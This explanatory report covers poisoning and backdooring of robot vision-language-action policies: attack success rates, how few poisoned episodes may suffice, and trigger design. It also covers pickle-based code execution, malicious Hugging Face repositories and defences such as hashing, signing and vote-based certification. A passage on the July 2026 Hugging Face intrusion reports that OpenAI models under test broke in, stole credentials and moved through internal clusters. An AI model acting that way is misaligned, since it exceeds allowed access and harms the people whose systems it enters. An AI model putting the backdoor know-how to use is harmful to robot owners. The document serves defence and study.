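| GoBA | 8–17% | 73–94% |
| BackdoorVLA | 11–18% | 70–94% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 75–80% | 89–99% |

The table's last column shows that five poisoned demonstrations were enough to ruin the task most of the time, although the middle column suggests that data poisoning at 1% mostly doesn't work. Papers that measure disruption can therefore report very different success rates from papers that measure substitute tasks, even for the same robot.

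Huang and colleagues found that the robot nearly always approached the trigger object under every attack, but could fail at later stages of the substitute task. In one of their tests, about half of all trials with GoBA failed between lifting the object and releasing it, and 45% of those with BackdoorVLA failed between releasing it and leaving it stable on the plate. The policies had learned to approach the object but not to finish the task reliably. Attacks that only freeze or open a gripper don't have these later stages.

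The lower poisoning rate probably doesn't fully explain why these attacks did worse than in their original papers. GoBA's success with π0 fell from 97% at a 10% rate to 13% at 1%, which the tenfold reduction in poison could plausibly explain. BackdoorVLA's success with OpenVLA fell from 61% at a 2% rate to 11% at 1%, a steep drop for half the poison. Huang and colleagues also used a new object and target task, and they required the object to stay in place for 12 consecutive time steps. In *AttackVLA*, the target movements came from the same benchmark as the clean data, so the policy may already have been trained on similar ones. Comparing poisoning rates within one paper is therefore more reliable than comparing them across papers.

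Their own method worked far better at 1%. Much of the gain came from redesigning the trigger object to suit the model, which an attacker can do without controlling the victim's training. In a test with OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, the full method completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials, compared with 20.4% with a plain object and 68.8% with the redesigned object but ordinary mixing of clean and poisoned data. That last version may have kept some of the researchers' special training signals, so it isn't a clean test of what someone could achieve by only submitting data. Even so, a contributor might be able to exceed the 8% to 18% scores.

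Huang and colleagues tested poisoning on a real robot arm, adding two poisoned demonstrations to 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed its own task in 72. Without the trigger, it completed its own task in only 48 of 80 trials, so some of those 72 failures would have happened anyway. The 46 trials in which it completed the attacker's task are stronger evidence that the poisoning worked, because a robot is unlikely to put the wrong cup on a plate by accident.

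A second study from November 2026, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, seems to show the opposite. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) tested TabVLA and SilentDrift at a 2% poisoning rate on SmolVLA, using two datasets from the SO-100 arm, and concluded that both attacks failed to implant a backdoor. This would be reassuring for hobbyists, who use this model and arm, but the numbers are less clear than the conclusion.

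| Dataset | TabVLA: attacker's action with the trigger | TabVLA: attacker's action without it | SilentDrift: attacker's action with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube sorting | 38% | 14% | 0% |
| Pick-and-place | 73% | 44% | 0% |

TabVLA's backdoor is meant to make the robot open its gripper, which a robot also has to do in normal work. The policy produced this action in 73% of cases with the trigger and 44% without it. The trigger added 24 to 29 percentage points, which suggests a weak, crude backdoor rather than none.

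The zeros for SilentDrift may be due more to the test than to the attack. Syeda and Elmahallawy gave each policy 100 recorded frames, without running a robot, and checked whether the first action in its output was close to the attacker's. SilentDrift's disturbance starts smoothly and builds up over the chunk, so it should be least visible in the first action. SilentDrift also relies on actions that describe changes in position, whereas the SO-100 family normally uses target positions, which don't accumulate errors in the same way. The result gives us reason to doubt that SilentDrift transfers to these arms unchanged, but it doesn't show that 2% contamination is safe.

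In the same paper, an attack's score did not always rise with the poisoning rate. One of Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks, which needs an arm position and an image pattern together, scored 41%, 15%, 43% and 80% on pick-and-place at poisoning rates of 10%, 15%, 25% and 30%. Differences between training runs are a likelier cause of the drop at 15% than the extra poison, so it is unwise to infer a safe threshold from any single figure.

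### Whether the rate or the number of episodes matters

The smallest successful attacks used training sets of a few hundred episodes. Pooled datasets are far larger, and there are two simple ways to extrapolate to them. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, a bigger dataset requires more poisoned episodes. If a fixed number of poisoned episodes is enough, a bigger dataset offers no protection and makes them harder to find.

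Bühler and Schutera applied their poisoning rate of roughly 1% to the 22,900 episodes behind the SmolVLA base model and estimated that an attack would need about 230 poisoned episodes. If the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, it would still be three. The table extends the same calculation to other datasets.

| Training set | Episodes | Poisoned episodes at 1% | Share made up by three episodes |
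|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera's clean episodes | 320 | 3 | 0.9% |
| justinstrong's combined set | 10,155 | 102 | 0.03% |
| SmolVLA pre-training data | 22,900 | 229 | 0.013% |
| Community version 3 | 50,622 | 506 | 0.006% |
| Open X-Embodiment | Over 1 million | Over 10,000 | Under 0.0003% |

An attacker could supply even 229 episodes without much difficulty. The SmolVLA data averaged 48 episodes per dataset, so five uploads of ordinary size would be enough, and one honest contributor to justinstrong's set supplied far more than 229. Getting 10,000 poisoned episodes into a collection from known laboratories would be much harder.

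The case that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as models grow comes from language models. Bühler and Schutera cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that 250 poisoned samples could reliably poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger language models usually train on more text, so 250 samples would be a smaller share of their training data.

Nobody has tested whether this holds for robots, and Bühler and Schutera call the question open. In the experiments that varied the amount of poison, the clean dataset stayed about the same size, so the number of poisoned episodes and the poisoning rate rose together, and either could have caused the results. To separate them, researchers could add the same three poisoned episodes to 320, 3,200 and 32,000 clean ones and train several policies on each set.

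The poisoning rate probably matters for some attacks. If training draws the same total number of examples from a small dataset and a large one, training on 323 episodes would draw the three poisoned ones about 70 times as often as training on 22,900. Huang and colleagues also found that clean and poisoned data compete in ordinary mixed training, pushing the model's parameters in conflicting directions in 68% of comparisons. In *AttackVLA*, the backdoor grew stronger during training and then weakened, which Li and colleagues attribute to the policy's growing reliance on clean data.

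Clean episodes may interfere little with a rare trigger word, because they don't contain the word and so give the policy little reason to unlearn what it means. If the trigger is an object on a table, thousands of clean episodes work against it by teaching the policy to ignore the clutter around its target. It therefore seems more plausible that a constant number of poisoned episodes is enough for rare words than for everyday objects, though this is a guess that an experiment could easily overturn.

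The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to robot data either. A poisoned text is one sample, but a 15-second episode at 30 frames a second gives the policy 450 frames to learn from. Three such episodes contain 1,350, although the picture never changes in Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, so most of those frames are near-copies. Pooled robot data also come from many arms, rooms and camera positions, and a trigger taught in one setting may not work in another. Because the SmolVLA data went into a base model, a backdoor in it would also have to survive the owner's fine-tuning.

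Until someone runs the experiment, a curator has to plan for both possibilities, which require very different amounts of work. Suppose a reviewer inspects randomly chosen episodes from the SmolVLA data and wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned one. If 229 are poisoned, the reviewer has to inspect about 300 episodes, or 75 minutes of video at 15 seconds each. If only three are poisoned, the number rises to about 14,500 episodes, or 60 hours. Someone fine-tuning on 323 episodes can watch all of them in under an hour and a half. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a poisoned episode on sight. That is realistic for Bühler and Schutera's frozen pictures, but SilentDrift's poisoned demonstrations look like successful ones.

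## Opening downloaded files without running hostile code

Someone has to open the files before a reviewer can watch an episode or test a base model, and some files can run a program on that person's computer. All known cases of robot data poisoning are researchers' experiments, but criminals have already used the Hugging Face Hub to spread programs that steal passwords.

### How a pickle file runs code

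Python programs often save data with pickle, a format built into the language. PyTorch, which underlies LeRobot and most other robot-learning tools, long used pickle by default for model weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python carries them out when it opens the file.

*Pickle Scanning*, a page in Hugging Face's Hub documentation, explains how loading a pickle can run hostile code. Some instructions in the file import a function from the software on the user's computer, and others call that function with values from the file. Legitimate model files use both, for example to run the PyTorch function that rebuilds a table of weights. But Python has a built-in function that runs any text as code, so a pickle that imports it can run whatever its author wrote. Hugging Face's harmless demonstration file printed a message and then returned the data the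 user expected. A real attacker would leave out the message, and the user would see a model load normally.

The code runs while the file is opening, so a user who loads a policy just to check its size has already run the attacker's program. Testing the policy in simulation afterward is too late to prevent this.

People still use the pickle format because it is convenient and can store nearly any Python object, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between programs that read pickle files. PyTorch has a "weights-only" mode that blocks most imports. This mode is much safer than ordinary loading, but it still executes instructions from an untrusted file, and it rejects some harmless models.

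### What safetensors stores

Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, that stores weights without any instructions. A safetensors file starts with a header, a short block of text that gives the name, dimensions, number format and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers. If the header describes a table of 1,000 rows and 500 columns with two bytes per number, the software copies one million bytes into a table of that shape. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't use one to run code.

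The program that reads a safetensors file could still have a bug. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI jointly had the security company Trail of Bits audit safetensors. Pickle runs code by design, whereas an attacker using safetensors would need to find a flaw that the auditors missed.

LeRobot users rarely need pickle for weights. LeRobot saves the weights in one safetensors file even when training runs on several graphics cards, according to Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026). Models from other research projects may still come as pickles, often with names ending in .pt, .pth, .bin or .pkl. A user can ask the publisher for a safetensors version. Users who convert the file themselves have to open the pickle first, so they need the same precautions as for any file that might be hostile.

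Safetensors protects only the weights. A policy also needs code that applies those weights to the robot's images and joint positions. LeRobot includes this code for the models it supports, but a new kind of model often comes with its own Python files.

### Scripts, plugins and a fake OpenAI repository

Some loading software can fetch Python files from a model's repository and run them. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many language and vision models use, this happens only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Model descriptions sometimes tell users to turn it on. Doing so gives the repository's owner the same access to the computer that the user has.

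Datasets can come with loading scripts, which are Python programs that download the data or convert them for training. Hugging Face's Datasets library dropped support for these scripts in version 4.0, but older installations can still run them. A dataset in the LeRobot format doesn't need a loading script, because LeRobot can read its Parquet tables and MP4 videos directly.

LeRobot can also run outside code through plugins. According to Hugging Face's description of version 0.7.0, released in November 2026, LeRobot automatically imports any installed package whose name starts with certain prefixes, such as "lerobot_robot_" or "lerobot_camera_". This makes new hardware easy to add, but a hostile package could run even if the user never selects the robot or camera it is supposed to support. Plugins can also supply policies and simulated environments, and developers can publish plugins without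 a review by LeRobot's maintainers.

Attackers don't need any of these features if they can persuade people to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 case in which a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. It copied the model's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

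The script displayed fake training output. On Windows, it also downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, this step failed without an error message. HiddenLayer, a security company, advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it.

The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated these figures, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of real victims is therefore unknown, and popularity is poor evidence that a repository is safe.

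Pinning the repository to one revision would not have made this script safe either. The script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did without changing the repository, even after someone had reviewed the code.

HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six more repositories under another account, most named after well-known language models. None of the seven was a robot model, but the method would work just as well with one. Robotics users may be easier to fool, because they are used to running scripts from legitimate projects.

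### What the Hub's malware scanners catch

The Hub scans every file each time someone uploads a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, the Hub displays a warning. A missing badge doesn't mean the file is clean, because the scan may still be pending or may have failed.

Hugging Face's general scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that doesn't detect pickle attacks, so it also runs a separate scan for pickles. This scan reads a pickle's instructions without executing them, lists the functions they would import, and highlights suspicious ones. The Hub also shows scan results from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, covers pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company. JFrog tries to reduce false alarms, because Hugging Face has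 found that code inside model files is not always malicious.

Attackers have got past these scans. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models that the Hub's pickle scanner had missed. The scanner relied on a list of dangerous functions, which can't include a method that nobody has thought of yet. The fake OpenAI repository also reached the top of the trending list despite the scans, and Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it. These cases don't show how often malicious files get through.

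A stricter check allows only functions on a list of those known to be safe. Fickling, a tool described in Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), can enforce this list whenever a Python program loads a pickle. This should stop many attacks that a list of dangerous functions would miss, but it will also block some harmless models that use unusual functions. It is simpler for a robot user to refuse pickle files altogether.

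A warning from any of the scanners is a good reason to reject a file. A clean result is much weaker evidence, and Hugging Face cautions that its pickle scan isn't foolproof and leaves the final check to the user. A publisher's signature establishes where a file came from but not whether it is safe.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's own servers also have to open files from strangers. In July 2026, an intruder broke in with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the Hub's dataset-processing software, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruder ran code on one machine, stole credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI models under test were responsible.

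Hugging Face at first said both flaws allowed code to run. One was in a dataset loader that accepted remote code, and the other was in the handling of a template in the dataset's configuration. Hugging Face described the first flaw differently in a later timeline, according to the security company Elastic. In that account, the first flaw involved HDF5, a scientific data format that many robotics laboratories use, and exposed files on the server, including secrets, while only the template flaw ran code.

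Data formats are much safer than pickle, but a flaw in the software that reads an HDF5 or configuration file can still give an attacker access to the machine. The same could happen with the Parquet tables and MP4 videos in a LeRobot dataset. Users should keep the software that reads these files up to date and open unfamiliar datasets on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

The intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps hosted on the Hub). It also verified that its published software packages were clean. It fixed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

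The finding about public files is reassuring, especially because investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack from. But Hugging Face published the finding within days of detecting the intrusion, while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. Users who recorded a file's hash outside the Hub before July can check that file themselves.

Hugging Face recommended that users review recent activity and replace their access tokens, the codes that let software act on their accounts. A thief with a token that allows uploads could publish poisoned episodes without the account's password.

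### A flaw in LeRobot's network software

Safe file formats don't protect a robot from flaws in its software. LeRobot had a serious flaw, CVE-2026-25874, in the part that lets a robot use a policy running on another computer.

Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes a setup in which a program on the robot's computer, the client, sends camera images and joint positions over a network to a policy server, which sends back action chunks. The server works out the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. Hugging Face found that this made the robot complete tasks about twice as fast. Using a separate server also lets a small computer control an arm with a policy too large for that computer to run.

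The two programs used pickle to read each other's messages. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the connection had no encryption and didn't check who was sending. Anyone who could reach either program over the network could send it a hostile pickle and run code on that computer. The attacker could do this without uploading anything to the Hub, even if the owner was using a sound policy trained on clean data. The Hacker News listed damaged models and effects on connected robots among the possible results.

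OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and lists LeRobot versions through 0.5.1 as affected. According to The Hacker News, a researcher reported the problem in December 2025. The maintainers acknowledged it in January and said that this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said that security in deployment had not been a strong focus because people had mainly used LeRobot for research and prototyping. The flaw was still unfixed in late April 2026, when Valentin Lobstein, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published the details.

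The flaw has probably been fixed since then, but the public record is unclear. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* listed version 0.6.0 as the planned fix. Hugging Face released that version on July 7, 2026, but its announcement doesn't mention the flaw. Nine days later, OSV updated its record and still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version. That is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0, but OSV may have kept the range from the original report. Users who need the network feature should install the current version, 0.7.0, and check that its client and server no longer use pickle to read messages.

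Some users still need an older version of GR00T, Nvidia's base model for robots, which LeRobot 0.6.0 replaced. Hugging Face told them to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, the last version known to have the flaw. They can avoid the network feature by running the policy on the computer connected to the robot. If that isn't possible, they should put the two computers on a private network that no other device can reach. This is sensible with newer versions of LeRobot too, since a policy server doesn't need to accept connections from the public internet.

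### A safe order for opening files

The following order assumes that the user has already checked the repository's name against a link from the publisher's own website.

1. **Download only files in safe formats.** For a LeRobot policy, that means safetensors for the weights and JSON for the settings. For a dataset, it means Parquet, MP4 and JSON. This prevents a pickle from running code as it opens.

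2. **Keep remote code off.** Get LeRobot from its official source, leave trust_remote_code off, and don't run scripts or install plugins from the repository. This would have prevented the theft of passwords through the fake OpenAI repository. If a model can't run without its own code, someone who understands the code should read it first, including anything it downloads.

3. **Open the files on an isolated machine without credentials.** A spare computer with no saved passwords, Hub token or cloud keys is the simplest choice. Disconnect it from the network once the files and software are in place. If a flaw in the reading software lets hostile code run anyway, this prevents it from stealing accounts, fetching more code or reaching other computers. A container, which separates a program from the rest of the same computer, is a weaker barrier. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the attacker escaped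 from the dataset-processing program to the machine underneath.

4. **Leave the robot disconnected.** Unplug both the data cable and the power to the motors. An SO-101 normally receives its commands through a USB port, so a hostile program on the computer could move the arm without using the policy at all. Disconnecting the arm prevents this while the user examines the files. The user can still run the policy on recorded images or in a simulator.

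Isolation becomes harder once users start real work. For example, LeRobot needs a token to upload new recordings and trained policies to the Hub. Users can limit the damage from token theft by giving the token access to only one repository, or by moving finished files to another computer and uploading them from there.

These steps protect the computer, but they don't reveal how the robot will behave. A safetensors file can still hold the weights of a backdoored policy. Bühler and Schutera's backdoored policy, for example, could pass every malware scan and open without running any hostile code.

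## Controlling what enters a repository or pooled dataset

Malware scans don't catch poisoned episodes, so hosts and curators need other controls. They can record exactly which files they accepted and who supplied them, and limit how far one contributor's data can change a policy. Users rely on these controls because few could inspect every episode in a large pool.

### Hashes and fixed revisions

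A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line task list or a gigabyte of weights. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with a matching one. This allows a simple check:

1. The curator reviews a file, computes its hash and publishes the hash.
2. The user downloads the file and computes the hash again.
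3. If the two codes differ, the user discards the file.

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends that curators and users each do their part of this hash check. The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The curator should also publish the hash outside the repository, because an attacker who can replace a file may be able to replace a hash stored beside it.

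A Hub revision extends the check to a whole repository. LeRobot can load a fixed revision if the user requests one. According to documentation on Mintlify, its revision setting accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Only a commit hash fixes the contents, because a branch changes with every upload and the repository's owner can move a tag to other files.

The loading examples in Hugging Face's documentation specify only the repository's name. When given only a name, a loader that Stanford adapted from LeRobot looks for a label for the dataset format's version. This label identifies how to read the files but doesn't prevent their contents from changing.

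LeRobot also reuses files already on the computer unless the user asks for a refresh, so two people can run the same command and train on different data. When streaming a dataset, the software reads episodes from the Hub during training without keeping a full copy, so there may be no files left to check afterward. Anyone who streams a dataset should write down the commit hash beforehand.

A failed hash check is harder to interpret with version 3 of the LeRobot format because episodes share files, so changing one episode changes the hash of the whole file. A curator who also hashes each episode's table rows can tell which episode's actions changed.

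### How digital signatures work

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not who made it. A digital signature connects the file to a signer. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the private key can create one.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works as follows:

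1. The signer's program computes a hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list. The list can cover weights, settings and datasets together.
2. The program signs the list with the private key and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The user's program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.
4. The program checks the signature with the public key and confirms that it belongs to the expected signer.

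One signature covers the whole list, so swapping any file invalidates the signature. IBM, which signs its Granite language models, tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files before they run the check.

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets people sign with an existing account instead of keeping a private key safe for years, which many would struggle to do. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that briefly ties a temporary key to that account. It also records the signing in a public log, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

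The user still has to know which account should have signed the files. For Granite, IBM gives the address granite.preview@ibm.com. A user who doesn't know the expected account could accept altered files that an attacker signed with their own account, because that signature would also be mathematically valid.

| Check | What a match proves | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is the one that someone hashed earlier | Who made it, or whether it is safe |
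| Commit hash | The repository's contents match one fixed version | Who made them, or whether they are safe |
| Signature | Someone with the signer's key or account signed these files | Whether a thief used the key or account, or whether the files are safe |

None of these checks can show that a file's contents are harmless. Google (2025) notes that signing protects users only if the infrastructure that trained the model was trustworthy. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, makes the same point about data. Hashes and signatures compare a file with its source, so they can't reveal changes that someone made before publishing it. If a hobbyist unknowingly trained on Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes and then signed the policy, the signature would be valid and the backdoor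 would still work.

### Who signs models and datasets

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face. These announcements cover models rather than datasets, and Cohere's and IBM's models are language models, so they offer little help to someone choosing a hobbyist's robot dataset. Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was also still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version, in October 2025.

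Automatic signing could extend signing to smaller publishers. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, that signed each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, so uploaders didn't need to learn anything new. But a thief who took over an account could also obtain valid signatures, because the site would treat the thief as the owner. Signing with a private key stored off the site would protect against this.

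The Hub lets users sign individual changes to a repository. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git, the system that tracks the changes, controls who can upload but doesn't check the author's name on a change, so someone with permission to upload can put another person's name on their work. The Hub marks a change "Verified" if its signature matches a key on the author's account and "Unverified" if it can't confirm the signature. Unsigned changes have no mark.

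A "Verified" mark on a signed change is evidence of which account made it, but weaker evidence of which person did, since a thief with full control of the account might add a new signing key. Signing is optional, so a missing mark doesn't suggest tampering.

### Keeping a record of where data came from

For most Hub datasets, the uploader describes the data's origin in a page of text called a dataset card. A good card names the robot, the place, the people who recorded the episodes and any later changes. But uploaders can write whatever they like, and many write almost nothing. A card is useful mainly because others can check its claims, for example by comparing the stated arm and camera positions with the videos.

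A bill of materials for AI is a more structured record, similar to an ingredient list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for one on May 12, 2026. The list is voluntary and covers the system, its models, datasets and security measures, among other things. It adds to the usual software inventory, for which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) gives separate guidance. The following entries would matter most for the brick-placing policy.

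| G7 entry | What to record for the brick-placing policy |
|---|---|
| Dataset identifier | The address of each dataset on the Hub |
| Dataset hash | A hash of the files that went into training, with the Hub revision beside it |
| Dataset provenance | Who recorded the episodes, how they recorded them, and who wrote or changed the instructions |
| Dataset dependency relationship | Which earlier datasets the training set came from |
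| Model description | The SmolVLA base model and the image-and-text model it started from |
| Model hash | A hash of the finished weights |

The most useful documentation for a pooled dataset is a list with one line per source, giving its repository, commit hash, contributor, download date and number of episodes. With such a list for SmolVLA, users could work out why the published community datasets contain several thousand fewer episodes than the paper reports. If a dataset later turned out to be poisoned, a curator could also find every policy trained on it, provided that the people who trained those policies kept similar records.

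The record has to include the curator's own changes. Hugging Face's *Community Dataset v1* explains that the SmolVLA team edited its task descriptions by hand. Writing new descriptions while watching the videos would have removed an attacker's trigger word but left the poisoned images and actions. Because the released descriptions differ from the contributors' originals, a later user without a record of the edits couldn't tell a curator's correction from tampering.

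The NSA guidance recommends a signed log that people can add entries to but not delete them from. Whoever changes the data signs the new version, and the old one stays in the log. Before each training run, the software checks the log's certificate, and training stops if the check fails. A Hub repository's history provides some of this protection, but an owner can condense the history or delete the repository. Curators should therefore keep their own copies of the revisions they used.

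The G7 group acknowledges that a bill of materials isn't enough without other security tools. An attacker can falsify only the entry that would reveal the attack and fill in the rest truthfully.

### Official guidance and the EU's AI Act

As well as asking data suppliers for records, the NSA guidance says that users should consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, because a curator who never looked for poisoned episodes could honestly sign it. The guidance also says that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide test results, from which a robot user can learn much more.

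It also suggests adding clean data until the poisoned examples are too few to matter. This would help only against attacks whose success depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. Nobody has settled which attacks on robots do, so curators shouldn't rely on a large pool for protection.

The guidance from March 2026 recommends keeping outside data on a separate system until tests are complete. It also says earlier joint reporting confirmed that attackers already poison AI training data, but it doesn't identify a case in that passage. The guidance gives no reason to think that anyone has poisoned a public robot dataset.

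All this guidance is voluntary. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components, but this duty doesn't apply yet. It was originally due to apply to many of these systems from August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that an amending law that moved this date is in force.

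According to the European Parliament, the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI safety components in products already under EU safety laws from August 2, 2028. The later date is probably the relevant one for an industrial robot. However, the amended law also includes a way to limit the Act in certain sectors, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Robot manufacturers therefore need to check whether their machines remain covered.

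The Article 15 duty falls on the company that provides the high-risk system, and uploading a dataset doesn't by itself make someone the system's provider. A manufacturer that trains on community data would therefore have to deal with the poisoning risk itself. A list of source revisions and a record of who reviewed them would make it much easier for the manufacturer to show that it had done so.

### Deciding whose data to accept

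Curators can also check contributors' identities, which makes it harder for an attacker to open many accounts or imitate a laboratory. This is realistic for a pooled dataset such as community version 3, which has only 235 contributors, because a curator could write to each of them. Checking everyone who shares LeRobot data would be much more work, since Cadene and colleagues counted more than 2,200 contributors by September 2025. Strict checks might also drive away hobbyists, and they don't help if someone has stolen a verified contributor's account.

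Review before merging means a second person approves each addition. On the Hub, outsiders can propose changes to a repository, which its owner can accept or reject. But owners can change their own repositories without anyone's approval, and LeRobot's standard recording command sends new episodes straight to the Hub. The important review therefore has to happen when a curator copies those episodes into a pool. The curator can easily read changes to the written instructions, but changes to videos and action tables need the content checks described in the next section.

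A waiting period gives reviewers time to look at new contributions. The NSA guidance recommends freezing edits until a review is finished and collecting material in a random order, so that an attacker can't time a last-minute change. The curator of a hackathon dataset could also copy the repositories before announcing which ones will be in the pool.

Limiting each contributor's share hinders only attacks that need a large share of the data. In community version 3, the largest contributor supplied 57 datasets, or 7.2%, and the second largest supplied 47. A limit of 15 datasets per account, just under 2%, would affect the ten largest contributors and remove at least 120 datasets. It would make an attack that needs 10% of the data much harder for one account, but an attacker who needs only three episodes would be well under any sensible limit.

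Curators should be careful about giving every contributor equal weight instead of capping each one's share. If training drew equally from all 235 contributors to community version 3, an account with three episodes would supply 0.43% of the examples, about 70 times its actual share of the data. A cap reduces the influence of large contributors without increasing that of tiny ones so much.

The table compares these controls with what the Hub provides and what Hugging Face describes doing for the LeRobot community datasets.

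| Control | Current use |
|---|---|
| Fixed revisions | Available, but LeRobot's basic examples don't use them |
| Signed changes | Optional on the Hub |
| Verified contributors | Not among the contribution rules for the pooled datasets |
| Review before merging | Checks of technical quality for versions 1 and 3, and hand-edited instructions for version 1 |
| Waiting period | None described |
| Limit per contributor | None described |

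For version 1, Hugging Face selected datasets by frame rate, number of episodes and video quality. Judging video quality might expose Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes, but probably not SilentDrift's. The rules for future contributions to version 3 specify consistent names, precise task descriptions and quality checks. These rules improve the data, but an attacker could follow all of them and still contribute poisoned episodes.

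Hugging Face has done more to control who can upload. Its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes access controls for organisations, and its *Changelog* lists two changes from June 2026. Automated systems can now publish models without storing a long-lived access token, and organisations on the Enterprise plan can create separate accounts with narrowly limited tokens for such systems. Both should reduce the damage from stolen credentials, but neither prevents a contributor from uploading poisoned episodes from their own account.

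### Training on separate groups and taking a vote

The controls so far try to keep poisoned data out, but another approach limits the effect of any that gets in. Levine and Feizi (2021) developed it for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They split the training data into non-overlapping groups, trained one model on each and let the models vote, so a poisoned example could affect only one model. This gives a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that holds however the attacker designed the poison.

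Suppose a curator divides a pool's contributors into 50 groups, with all of each contributor's episodes in the same group, and trains a policy on each group. When the robot is holding a brick, the policies vote 35 to 15 to keep the gripper closed rather than open it.

At worst, an attacker who corrupts one group moves one vote from "closed" to "open", which reduces the lead by two. With m corrupted groups, the vote becomes:

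closed = 35 − m, open = 15 + m

With nine corrupted groups, "closed" still wins by 26 to 24, but a tenth ties the vote at 25 to 25. The same reasoning applies if the data was already poisoned before the vote. If the robot's owner sees a vote of 35 to 15 and no more than nine groups contain poison, clean data would have produced the same decision.

The guarantee depends on the number of corrupted groups, regardless of how many poisoned episodes each contains. It therefore holds whether attacks on robots need a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of episodes. But an attacker with ten accounts could corrupt ten groups, so the curator still needs some control over contributors' identities.

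The groups also have to be separate. If all 50 policies start from the same SmolVLA base model, a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. The curator would also have to calculate normalisation statistics separately for each group, because one contributor's extreme values could otherwise change how the data is scaled for all 50 policies. The certificate covers only the data that the curator divided into groups.

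Each vote has its own margin. If the policies split 26 to 24 a moment later, a single corrupted group could produce a tie. A certificate shows only that the poison didn't change the decision, not that the decision was correct, because all 50 policies might have learned the same mistake from clean data.

In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) extended this method to sequences of decisions in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from recorded attempts and a score for each outcome. They divided the recordings into groups, trained a policy on each and had the policies vote on every action. One certificate gives the number of poisoned recordings that a single decision can withstand. Another gives a minimum total score for a whole run, which is harder to calculate because one changed action can lead to situations the system wouldn't otherwise have met.

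Wu and colleagues also found that counting votes from several recent moments could strengthen the guarantees. They tested their method on two Atari games and simulated highway driving, where the policy chooses from a short list of actions. LeRobot users normally train by imitation and have no scores, but the certificate for single decisions doesn't need them.

### The cost of voting, and why robot actions are difficult

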